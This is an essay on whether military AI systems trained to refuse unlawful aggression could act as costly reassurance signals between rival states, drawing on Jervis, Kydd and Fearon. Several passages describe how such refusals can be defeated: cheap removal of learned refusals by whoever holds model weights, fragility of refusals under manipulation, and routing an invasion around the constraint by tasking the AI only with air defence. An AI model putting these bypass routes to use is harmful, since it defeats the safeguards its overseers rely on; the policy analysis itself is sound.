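# Anti-aggression constraints in military AI as costly signals in the security dilemma

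## The security dilemma and military AI that refuses aggression

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Two rival states, A and B, might each field AI systems that plan and run military operations, from drafting a campaign to steering drones, without being sure what the other intends. When A's generals see B's systems improve, they speed up their own programme, and B's generals then do the same. Both states may end up poorer and in more danger, although neither wanted a fight.

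An anti-aggression constraint is one proposed way out of the security dilemma. It makes a military AI system refuse to help start an unlawful attack on another state but leaves it free to help in defence. If state A built this constraint into its systems and state B could check it, B would have a reason to fear A less. B would also learn something about what A's forces will not do, and could exploit that knowledge if it wanted land or concessions.

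### How the dilemma works

The security dilemma arises because there is no authority above states. If A fears B, it has no police to call, and no court can hold B to its promises. The political scientist John Herz, who named the problem, described in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) groups that live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity". Each gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure. The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Herz saw fear as the source of conflict between groups, while Butterfield traced the fear itself to people's inability to grasp that their own peaceful purposes might look threatening to others. Butterfield also held that leaders had no prospect of overcoming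 this mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought.

B's leaders cannot be sure what A's leaders intend, because governments keep secrets and sometimes deceive. Even if B knew what A wants today, A's intentions could change. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the starting point for most later work, Jervis (1978) pointed out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a peaceful course. B therefore has to plan for whoever governs A in ten years. Jervis illustrated the problem with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all keep to their posts, and every one of them prefers that outcome, but a hunter who doubts the others will leave to chase a rabbit.

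Weapons seldom settle doubts about a state's intentions, because most can be used for both attack and defence. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was only half right, because Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that same navy put German colonies and trade at risk in every dispute.

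Leaders tend to overlook this about their own arms. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Jervis used the exchange to show how the error compounds. Officials who think their own peacefulness is obvious take a rival's alarm as proof that the rival has hostile intentions. But the dilemma can arise without this error. In his teaching notes *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera reserves the term "security dilemma" for conflicts in which a state knows that its measures threaten others and sees no other way to be safe. Two states in that position would need another way to be safe, because better understanding would not help them.

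Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a rival can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. When attack is easier and the postures look alike, even a state satisfied with the status quo has reason to strike first. Jervis called this world "doubly dangerous" and thought Europe before 1914 came close to it, because its leaders believed attack had the advantage and saw little difference between the postures. He called a world where defence is easier and the postures can be told apart "doubly stable".

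For A and B, the visible difference between offensive and defensive postures matters most. Jervis argued that a stronger defence only softens the dilemma, while a clear distinction between the postures "comes close to abolishing it". Peaceful states can then recognise one another, and an aggressor has to reveal itself by building offensive weapons before it can use them. An anti-aggression constraint is an attempt to create that distinction in software when it isn't visible in the hardware.

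Scholars dispute how much the dilemma explains. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost invariably makes them compete; he rejects the theory that ties its severity to offence and defence. If he is right, a constraint could do little more than slightly ease the rivalry between A and B. Jervis himself later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War, as Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Some rivals want incompatible things, and their fear of each other is then well founded. Booth and Wheeler hold that the dilemma ends once B concludes that A is a definite threat, even if B has misread A; B then faces what they call a "strategic challenge".

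### What AI adds

Systems like those of A and B are plausible. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, cites a March 2025 press report that US combatant commands, which direct American forces, were to get generative AI for operational planning and wargaming.

Much of what makes such a system formidable is software, which B cannot photograph. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A and B are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead, and they might go to war with each expecting to win. Data centres are easier to find, but the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and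 military programmes, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A satellite picture of A's data centre therefore shows B that A has computing power, but very little about how A uses it.

Planning software also combines attack and defence more thoroughly than most weapons do, because software that can plan how to bring three divisions up to a threatened border can also plan how to send them across it. Jervis describes some equipment as almost purely defensive, such as a line of forts, which cannot occupy enemy territory, and Russia's different railway gauge, which hinders an invader. Military experts at an interwar disarmament conference held that arms unable to move under their own power were good only for defending a state's own soil, but this mobility test cannot be applied to planning software.

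Rendall and colleagues also warn that automation will leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, predicts that opaque military systems will bring more misunderstanding and unintended escalation. These are forecasts, and Rendall and colleagues allow that very advanced AI could instead help monitor arms agreements and might be less prone to the misjudgements that lead people into war. AI also differs from older arms in a way that helps A. Engineers cannot build a tank that works only in just wars, but they can at least try to train a system that reads orders to refuse some of them.

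### What the constraint refuses and what it permits

The anti-aggression constraint is a proposal, and its nearest published form is in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The paper suggests that the United States write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. *Mind The Gap* (2026) discusses a broader concept, "treaty-following AI", which it takes from Maas and Olasunkanmi. Treaty-following AI agents carry out their principals' instructions loyally but refuse to violate a designated treaty. An anti-aggression constraint covers only the ban on attacking other states and leaves everything else to ordinary command.

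Jervis remarked that soldiers who believed only defensive wars to be just would fight badly in a war of conquest, if they fought at all. A military AI that refuses aggression would apply a similar scruple to planning. Suppose A's government orders an invasion of B. The system would refuse to draft the campaign, choose the opening targets, schedule the troop movements or run the cyberattack meant to disable B's radar on the first night. If B attacked A, the same system would intercept B's missiles, strike launchers inside B and plan the counter-offensive to retake a lost province. It would also help defend an ally under attack. Its refusal depends on whether the war is lawful, not on the type of operation. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council.

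The permission has to be this wide because peaceful states need offensive means too. Jervis noted that they need them when defence costs far more than attack, when they must recover territory lost in the opening weeks, and when they must advance to make an enemy accept peace or to save an ally. A system that refused every offensive operation would leave A unable to attack in any of these cases.

A constraint this wide requires someone or something to judge who started the war. Pre-emption makes that judgment difficult. According to the account Jervis quotes, the French government in 1799 wanted only to protect the Republic and its satellites, but believed it needed an offensive to do so. If B masses troops on the border, A's officers will call their own first strike defensive. The designers must decide beforehand how close B's attack must be for the system to classify that strike as defensive.

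Defensive weapons can also protect an attacking force. Jervis wrote that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that shielded the battlefield. A's staff could plan an invasion by hand and leave only the air defence to the AI, which would then help the invasion without receiving an aggressive order. Designers could make the system withhold its help in a war that A had started, but A would then lose its air defence when B hit back. B would want to know whether A's system had this restriction.

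The constraint is meant to be hard for the operator or the general who gives the order to remove, but it is less secure against the state that owns the system. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour after training, can cheaply undo the refusals it learned in training. A government set on war can therefore remove its own constraint, though this would cause some delay and carry some risk that B notices.

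### Four measures that resemble it

A human-approval rule requires a person to authorise an attack before the machine carries it out. It does not stop aggression that the people in charge want. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a control architecture of this general kind. It records who authorised an engagement, and a "legal interlock" blocks any engagement outside the mission plan, while the commander and the legal officer still judge whether an attack is lawful. If the mission plan is the invasion of B, the interlock lets the invasion proceed. Several governments' assurances about keeping humans in control of nuclear launches likewise cover who makes the decision, without limiting what they may decide.

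Rules on lawful targets come from humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight and applies equally to both sides, whoever began the war. AI models already follow such rules to some degree. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado tested eight language models with 322 requests that would breach that law, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the time, and the best more than 98 percent. The framework paper calls these refusals fragile, with no guarantee that they would survive long exchanges or determined manipulation. A more basic problem for B is that a system that refused every one of these requests could still plan the conquest of B, as long as the plan spared civilians.

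A no-first-use policy is a government's public promise not to be the first to use a certain weapon, usually a nuclear one. A could keep such a promise and still invade B with tanks. The promise also doesn't change the weapons, so a leader who abandons it can order their first use the same day. A military AI with an anti-aggression constraint would refuse such an order until engineers had altered the system.

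A limit on capability removes the means of aggression. Before the United States entered the First World War, for example, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. Patell and Guest distinguish AI systems that lack a dangerous ability from systems that have it but will not use it "even if the operator requested" it. The anti-aggression constraint is of the second kind. A's system is still fully able to plan an offensive, which makes it useful for retaking lost ground, but B must accept that the ability is still there.

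### Would B feel safer, or see an opening?

Suppose B has inspected A's systems and believes that the constraint is real. Booth and Wheeler distinguish the dilemma of interpretation B then faces, over what A's conduct means, from the dilemma of response, over what to do about it. If B had armed out of fear, it could now slow its own programme, and A, seeing that, could slow down too. If B wants A's border province, it now knows that A's systems will not help A strike first, however threatening B's build-up becomes, so B can choose when to attack. Scholars who attribute most wars to mutual fear expect the constraint to calm B, while those who attribute them to aggressors who doubt their victims' resolve expect B to press harder. A has to decide whether to build the constraint without knowing which kind of state B is.

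## Two explanations of war: the spiral model and the deterrence model

Two models of how wars start give opposite advice on how A should handle its uncertainty about B. Jervis compared them in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), calling them the spiral model and "deterrence". Van Evera's teaching handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, uses the term "deterrence model" because the ideas Jervis grouped under "deterrence" amount to a model. The name can mislead. Glaser (1992) points out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that deterrence theory in general leaves open how expansionist a rival is and how it will interpret concessions, while the deterrence model takes a position on both.

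### The premises

The spiral model, applied to A and B, has four premises:

1. B wants to keep what it has, and its differences with A are small enough to settle.
2. Each state overestimates the other's hostility. A also expects, wrongly, that threats will make B behave better.
3. Firmness frightens or angers B, which widens its aims or becomes readier to fight for them. A decides that its first threat was too mild and makes a stronger one.
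4. Concession calms B, because B was acting out of fear.

The deterrence model has these:

1. B wants to expand. It isn't afraid of A, which it knows to be content with things as they are.
2. B underestimates A's resolve. A also expects, wrongly, that a concession will satisfy B.
3. Firmness holds B back, because B sees that A will fight.
4. Concession persuades B that its threats worked, so it demands more. When A finally draws a line, B doesn't believe the warning and crosses it.

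In both models, then, states stumble into war because they misjudge each other, but the misjudgements are opposite.

Van Evera's handout gives three reasons why governments make the spiral model's mistake. Officials excuse their own aggressive acts as forced on them by the other side, and assume that the other side knows this. Schoolbooks and patriotic speeches leave out a country's past injuries to its neighbours, so a neighbour's grievance looks like malice. Leaders also often believe that other states give in to threats, although states more commonly resist. Van Evera counts Kaiser Wilhelm II among these leaders.

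Scholars disagree about whether a spiral requires misperception. Van Evera reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception, whereas *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the model's "rational foundation". A constraint could help in either case. If B has misjudged A, the constraint gives B a reason to reconsider, and if B is right that A's forces endanger it, the constraint reduces the danger.

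### Britain and Germany before 1914

The standard example of the spiral model is the rivalry between Britain and Germany. Germany began building a battle fleet in the late 1890s. Britain built more ships and settled its colonial quarrels with France and then with Russia, and many in Berlin thought Germany was being encircled. In 1912 Admiral Tirpitz, who had created the fleet, warned that the understanding between Britain and France had in effect become an offensive alliance. According to the spiral model, each country's precautions confirmed the other's fears.

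British officials disagreed about Germany at the time. In 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office urged firmness in a memorandum, and Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the office's senior official, wrote a rebuttal. Later writers have been similarly divided over Crowe. According to Classics of Strategy, a website on strategic thought, one school credits him with foresight, while the other says his prophecy was self-fulfilling because he helped make hostility to Germany an institutional habit.

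Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, wrote that we still cannot be sure whether the British judged Germany correctly. He suspected that German leaders would have gone to war in July 1914 even if they had known they would face Britain as well as France and Russia. He also thought that such a powerful, restless and paranoid country was a menace whether or not it sought to dominate Europe. This weakens the spiral reading, but proof that Germany wanted the war would not refute it. Glaser notes that a critic would also have to show that insecurity was not the reason Germany wanted it.

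### Munich and after

The standard case for the deterrence model is the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Within six months German troops were in Prague, and in September 1939 they invaded Poland. On the deterrence reading, Hitler concluded from Munich that Britain would back down, so he discounted its promise to defend Poland.

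Jervis thought this reading only half right. In his view, the appeasers completely misread Hitler, but their critics failed to see that only a war could stop him. Jervis argued that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, while the military balance favoured them. That makes Munich an awkward case for the deterrence model, in which firmness keeps the peace. The main dissenter is the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who portrayed Hitler as an opportunist whom Western leaders misled by giving way. Firmness might have deterred such an opportunist.

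It is also unclear what Hitler expected. In the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight at all. According to Jervis in *Deterrence and Perception*, by September he expected Britain and France to fight but doubted that they would continue once he had beaten Poland. To deter him, Britain would have had to convince him that it would keep fighting after early defeats, which is much harder to show in advance than a willingness to enter the war.

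The Korean War fits the deterrence model better. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) wrote that it was now clear that Stalin authorised the North Korean invasion of 1950 only because he was convinced the United States would not resist.

The two standard cases are also connected. British leaders in the 1930s in effect applied the spiral model to an aggressor, believing that German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement. Jervis attributes this belief partly to the lessons they had drawn from the previous war.

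### What each model predicts when A constrains its AI

Suppose A installs the constraint and B's inspectors confirm that it works. If the spiral model describes B, then B has lost one of its reasons to arm, and the arms race can begin to reverse, though perhaps slowly. Jervis observed that leaders pay most attention to dramatic events, such as crises and new weapons, and can treat cooperation as a non-event. They also tend to see threatening motives in actions that a disinterested observer would call partly cooperative. A refusal trained into software is less dramatic than a crisis or a new weapon, so A may have to draw attention to it.

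If the deterrence model describes B, the constraint does not reassure B, because B was never afraid of A. B already knew that A was satisfied with the status quo, so it looks for another explanation of the constraint and concludes that A is unwilling to fight. B then demands the border province and discounts A's warning that it will defend the territory. If A had adopted the constraint soon after B made threats, B would have even more reason to think that threats work.

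Yet the deterrence model applies less neatly to the constraint than to a surrender of territory. In that model, an aggressor holds back when it expects its victim to fight, and A's constrained systems would fight as hard as before if B attacked. Someone who objects on deterrence grounds has to believe either that B will mistake the constraint for weak resolve or that A's safety depended on being able to strike first.

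Another assumption of the deterrence model is that a retreat on one issue lowers a state's credibility on others. The evidence for this was thin when Jervis reviewed it in 1982. He found that scholars knew "remarkably little" about how judgements of credibility form. For example, the Soviet Union took several actions that harmed American interests after the American defeat in Vietnam, but it was hard to show that a lower opinion of American resolve explained them better than local conditions or growing Soviet power did.

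### A dispute about the rival

Jervis concluded that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about the rival's intentions. The idea came to him at a conference in Berkeley in about 1964, where he heard talks by Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of deterrence, and Anatol Rapoport, one of its critics. He told Gavin in *An Interview with Robert Jervis* (2019) that he had decided the two men had the same general theory of the world but differed over how the Soviet Union would respond to threats or conciliation.

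Both models can therefore be true, but of different rivals. Good Authority, a political science website, gives the example of offering a compromise. A state content with the status quo will probably accept it, while a leader like Hitler will see it as a lack of resolve and become more aggressive.

The two kinds of rival can look alike to A. If B arms faster each year and its speeches grow angrier, that fits both a spiral and a plan of conquest. Jervis gives the example of the United States and Japan in the 1930s. Threats and countermeasures escalated for years before Pearl Harbor, and misperceptions were common, but the escalation largely revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China. Historians have had a similar argument about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted it and that Britain and France inflated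 a trivial quarrel. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America was at stake from the beginning.

Some rivals fit neither model. Glaser asks separately whether a state is greedy, meaning that it wants more than security, and whether it feels insecure, while the two models combine these questions. The table applies his distinction to B.

| | B feels secure | B feels insecure |
|---|---|---|
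| B is not greedy | Little reason for conflict; the constraint changes little | Spiral model; the constraint calms B |
| B is greedy | Deterrence model; the constraint may tempt B | Neither model; the constraint may calm B's fear and tempt its greed |

Glaser considers the insecure and greedy state the most important type that the two models overlook. If B is such a state, A would need to reassure and deter it at the same time.

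Some states are too insecure to be reassured. Jervis cites Henry Kissinger's argument that revolutionary regimes are disruptive for this reason. Even though such a state has defensive motives, conciliating it would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

Jervis never fully settled on one model for the Cold War. In *How I Got Here* (2020), he recalled starting with a strong bias toward deterrence and growing more sympathetic to the spiral model as he read more history, and said his conclusions "remain fluid". He advised states to choose policies that won't fail disastrously if they have misjudged the rival, which means reassuring without emboldening an aggressor and deterring without setting off a spiral. An anti-aggression constraint looks like a candidate for such a policy, but Jervis warned that neither governments nor academics had fully worked out how to combine reassurance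 and deterrence.

### Van Evera's conditions

Van Evera's handout lists four conditions for judging whether concessions or threats will work better. He wrote them with demands for things like territory in mind, but they can be applied to the constraint.

Which model applies depends most obviously on whether the other state is an aggressor. Van Evera adds that it matters whether the state knows it is one. An aggressor that knows its own aims assumes that A knows them too, so it takes any concession as weakness. Some aggressors don't see themselves as aggressors. Van Evera's example is Wilhelm II's Germany, which he describes as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Conciliation may be safer with such states, because they see threats as unprovoked.

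Van Evera also asks whether the other state's claim is legitimate, because giving in to an illegitimate claim sets a broad precedent and suggests more general weakness. The constraint does well on this test. B's claim is that A should not attack it, which international law already requires, so A can accept the claim without implying that it would also give B a province.

A state that receives a concession is more likely to credit its own threats if it is strong, and the justice of its case if it is weak. A would therefore run less risk of being misunderstood if it adopted the constraint while it was clearly ahead of B. If A waited until B had caught up, B could take the same constraint as a sign of fear.

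The last condition is whether the concession adds to the other side's power. Van Evera calls such resources cumulative, because a rival that gains them wants more now that it can take more. The Sudetenland was cumulative because Germany took over the Czechoslovak border fortifications there. A constraint gives B no land, factories or weapons. It could still strengthen B indirectly if B armed without fear of a first strike, or learned something about A's technology while checking the constraint.

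Three of these conditions favour the constraint, or can be made to favour it with good timing, but none removes the need to know whether B is an aggressor.

### Assuming the worst

Offensive realists, most famously John Mearsheimer, would tell A not to rely on any estimate of B's intentions. They think A should prepare for what B could do and gain power whenever the drawbacks are acceptable. Cold War planners often reasoned similarly about intentions. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes how analysts estimated Soviet intent from Soviet capabilities and worst-case scenarios.

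Offensive realism differs from the deterrence model, although both support a policy of firmness. The deterrence model attributes aggression to characteristics of the particular state, such as its leader or political system. Offensive realists attribute it to the absence of any authority above states, so a frightened B might attack A for much the same reasons as an ambitious one. Reassurance would then have little lasting effect on either kind of state.

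The usual reply is that assuming the worst also does harm, because it deepens the security dilemma whenever B is a security seeker. States also differ in how much a wrong guess would hurt them, so a rule that every state must assume the worst doesn't suit them all. Jervis argues that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and he compares Britain with Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable government, could wait until an aggressor had shown itself and still stop it, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would by then have been in grave danger.

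### A break-even sum

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the two models lead to different decisions. Let p be the chance that B is a security seeker whom A can reassure. If B is one, the constraint avoids a spiral and A gains 20. If B is an aggressor, it exploits the constraint and A loses 60. Leaving the AI unconstrained has a payoff of zero.

On average, the constraint is then worth 20p − 60(1 − p), or 80p − 60, so A should build it only if p is above 0.75, meaning that A is more than 75 percent sure of B. If A's defences are strong enough to limit the loss from exploitation to 15, the average becomes 35p − 15, and p needs to be above only 0.43. In general, the break-even point is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

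Two of A's advisers could agree about B and still disagree about the constraint. Suppose both put p at 0.6. The adviser who puts the loss from exploitation at 60 expects an average loss of 12 from the constraint, while the one who puts it at 15 expects an average gain of 6. More intelligence on B's intentions wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreement, so they need to argue about A's defences. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was partly of this kind. Jervis writes that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Its advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

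Leaders can leave the gain from avoiding a spiral out of their reasoning altogether. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, once argued that if Americans were in doubt about Soviet intentions, they should build up their arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, the build-up would be needed, and if they weren't, the only loss would be wasted money. Jervis quotes this as an example of leaders assuming that a peaceful rival won't feel threatened. That assumption shrinks A's gain from 20 to almost nothing. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 60, A would have to be more than 98 percent sure that B was peaceful. An offensive realist gets a similar result by making the loss enormous, because A's survival is at stake. With a loss of 2,000 and a gain of 20, the break-even point is 99 percent.

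So the dispute is about how likely B is to be a security seeker and how badly the constraint would expose A if B weren't one. That exposure depends on how much of A's defence the constraint takes away, which could be a great deal or very little.

The sum leaves out that A can revise p after seeing B's response. If B slows its own programme, A can raise its estimate, and if B presses on the border, A should lower it. How much A should revise p depends on how easily an aggressor could fake the friendly response. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse a repeated security dilemma in which states gradually learn their opponent's type, and in which spirals, traps and cycles of conflict are possible. If A can withdraw the constraint after a bad response, a trial may be worthwhile even when p is somewhat below the break-even point, because the loss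 would be smaller and A would know more about B.

B may also change. Glaser argues that a state's military policy can shift the balance of power within a rival's government. Moderates in B could cite A's constraint as evidence that restraint brings benefits, while hardliners could claim that their own pressure had produced it. The chance that B is a security seeker would then depend partly on which group won the argument.

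A can learn from any of this only if its leaders are willing to change their minds. Jervis advised people who debate such policies to ask themselves what the adversary could do that they would accept as evidence against their own view. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* quotes this advice from Jervis's 1976 book. A's advisers could write down their answers before they install the constraint and see how B responds.

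## When a restraint counts as evidence of peaceful intent

If A installs the constraint, B has to infer whether A is a security seeker, which arms out of fear, or an aggressor. Game theorists call this hidden fact A's type. The constraint is evidence of A's type only if aggressors are less likely than security seekers to install it.

### Why a promise tells B little

Suppose A's president announces that A will never use AI to attack B. A security seeker would say this because it is true, and an aggressor would say it because B might then lower its guard. Either would give up almost nothing by saying it, so B can't tell from the announcement which one A is. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk.

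Talk can fail even between two states that both want peace. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that are unsure whether military technology favours attack. If it does, each state does best by defecting, whatever the other does. If it favours defence, each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the technology. A state with a very low reading is certain that attack has the advantage, so it defects. A state with a slightly higher reading defects because it worries that its rival's reading was very low. As long as defecting is not too risky, the same worry leads states with successively higher readings to defect, until neither state cooperates even when both correctly believe that defence has the advantage.

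Acharya and Ramsay then let the states talk before acting. When only one state could speak, the outcome did not change. When both could send one of two messages, under some conditions neither ever cooperated. Acharya and Ramsay acknowledge that this result isn't general. Baliga and Sjöström found in 2004 that talk can make cooperation more likely when each state is unsure what arming costs the other. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes point out that Acharya and Ramsay's states can only talk, so the model doesn't show whether a costly act would work better.

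A restraint is credible evidence of peaceful intent only if it would be costly to a state that was lying about its intent, though it need not be costly to an honest one (Yoder 2026, *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*). Similarly, a used-car seller who lets the buyer's mechanic look under the bonnet loses half an hour if the car is sound, but loses the sale if the engine is cracked.

Few reassuring signals are this easy for an honest state to send. A state that really would fight for a disputed island can often show its resolve with little sacrifice. But most reassuring acts, such as cutting arms, make a peaceful state more vulnerable as well as hampering an aggressor. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to take such steps, and Yoder argues that this makes it easier for aggressors to pass as peaceful. An aggressor that does nothing reassuring doesn't stand out if many peaceful states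 do nothing either.

### Kydd's reassurance game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when a costly act can reveal a state's type. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, presented the theory, and he developed it in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Yoder and Haynes set out the game with simple numbers. There are two states, and each knows its own type but not the other's. They choose at the same time whether to cooperate, for instance by holding back a weapons programme, or to defect. The payoffs to each type are:

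| Outcome | Security seeker gets | Aggressor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Two security-seeking states are in Rousseau's stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if the other does. An aggressor has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so it does better by defecting whatever the other state chooses.

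Kydd defines trust, t, as the probability a state assigns to the other being a security seeker. In a one-round version of the game, a security seeker that expected only fellow security seekers to cooperate would get 2t − (1 − t) on average from cooperating and t from defecting, so it would cooperate only if t were above 0.5. Two security seekers that each put t at 0.3 would both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

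Kydd has the two states play two rounds. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the first round matters. After the first round, each state sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again.

Suppose trust starts at 0.3, and each state takes cooperation in the first round as proof of peaceful intent. In the second round, security seekers cooperate only with a state that cooperated in the first. The table gives each type's average total over both rounds, if it expects security seekers to cooperate in the first round and aggressors to defect.

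| Weight of first round | Security seeker cooperates at first | Security seeker defects at first | Aggressor cooperates at first | Aggressor defects at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.20 |

With a weight of 1, the security seeker does better by cooperating and the aggressor by defecting. This is a separating outcome, because their first moves reveal their types. With a weight of 2, the security seeker is too afraid of being exploited to cooperate, so both types defect. This is a pooling outcome, and the other state learns nothing from it.

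When the first round has a weight of 0.2, the aggressor cooperates too, because it gives up little now for a chance to exploit the other state later. Cooperation then no longer distinguishes an aggressor from a security seeker. When trust is as low as 0.3, aggressors cooperate some of the time in the first round, and security seekers trust a cooperator some of the time in the second. When trust starts high and the first round matters little, both types cooperate in the first round and the aggressor cheats in the second.

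Kydd found that reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The payoffs above meet this condition because both types run the same risk by cooperating, but only a security seeker has a reason to take it for the sake of mutual cooperation. If the other state defects, either type loses 1 by cooperating instead of defecting. If the other state cooperates, a security seeker gains 1 by cooperating too, while an aggressor loses 1.

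The condition can fail if exploitation hurts peaceful states much more than it hurts aggressors. If a security seeker with a small army lost 5 from being exploited, and an aggressor with a large one still lost 1, no first-round weight would separate them at a trust of 0.3. The security seeker would cooperate only if that weight were below about 0.19, and the aggressor would imitate it at any weight below 0.6. Offensive realists think real states are usually in a position like this. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem," in which a signal is either so risky that peaceful states won't send it or so safe that aggressors will.

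Kydd argues that the right stakes always exist when both types lose equally from being exploited. His 2005 book, as quoted by Yoder and Haynes, says that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", though they need to start with something smaller. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may still describe how leaders behave. Players in their laboratory cooperated less often than the model predicts.

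The right stakes may still be hard to find. With the payoffs in the table, any weight between 0.6 and 1.5 separates the types when trust is 0.3, but only weights between 0.2 and 0.25 do when trust is 0.1. Real leaders would have to find that narrow range without knowing the other side's payoffs.

For A, the weight is roughly how much of its military AI it constrains. If A constrained only the software that orders spare parts, an aggressor could easily do the same. If A had to constrain every system at once, even a security seeker might be too afraid of the exposure to do it. Constraining the systems of the one command that faces B might be about right. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) formalizes the common intuition that trust begins with small gestures. Kydd also used the reassurance theory to interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

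### Four kinds of cost

Kydd's game leaves open what form the cost should take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two forms. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word. The usual example is a public threat or commitment that voters may punish him for abandoning. A leader sinks costs by incurring them immediately, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, which he regarded as a puzzle because real leaders sometimes seem to. Leaders in the model also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

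Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The price depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
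| It pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

Instalment costs are future payments that a state has committed to. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base. If the state can stop paying, it may also have to tie its hands so that others believe the payments will continue.

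Reducible costs are costs that a state incurs now and can recover, at least partly, by doing what it said it would do. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was an inconvenience if there was no war, but it would have made a war less costly. A state that wanted to reassure its neighbours could instead spend money on border forts, which would help it defend itself but be of little use in an invasion.

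Quek notes that most real signals combine several of these. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money immediately, improves the odds of winning, and publicly commits the leader.

Quek's examples are mostly threats, and sunk costs work less well for reassurance. A state that would fight for an island values it more than a bluffer does, so it will pay more to be believed. But an aggressor may pay more than a peaceful state to seem peaceful, because both benefit if B stops arming against them and the aggressor also gets a less well-guarded target. Burning money would therefore not reliably show that A is peaceful, and A needs a signal whose cost falls on aggression.

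### What kind of signal the constraint is

An anti-aggression constraint mostly ties A's hands. A faces the main disadvantage only if it orders an invasion, because it would then have to plan without the model or retrain it, which would delay the attack and might alert B.

A would suffer for breaking an ordinary promise only if voters or other governments chose to punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. The constraint doesn't depend on voters, because the refusal itself causes the delay. But the delay must still hurt A enough to deter a breach. Patell and Guest argue that tied hands reassure only if even a very aggressive state would lose more than it gained by breaking the commitment. Otherwise, such a state can feign restraint, wait for its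 chance and then renege.

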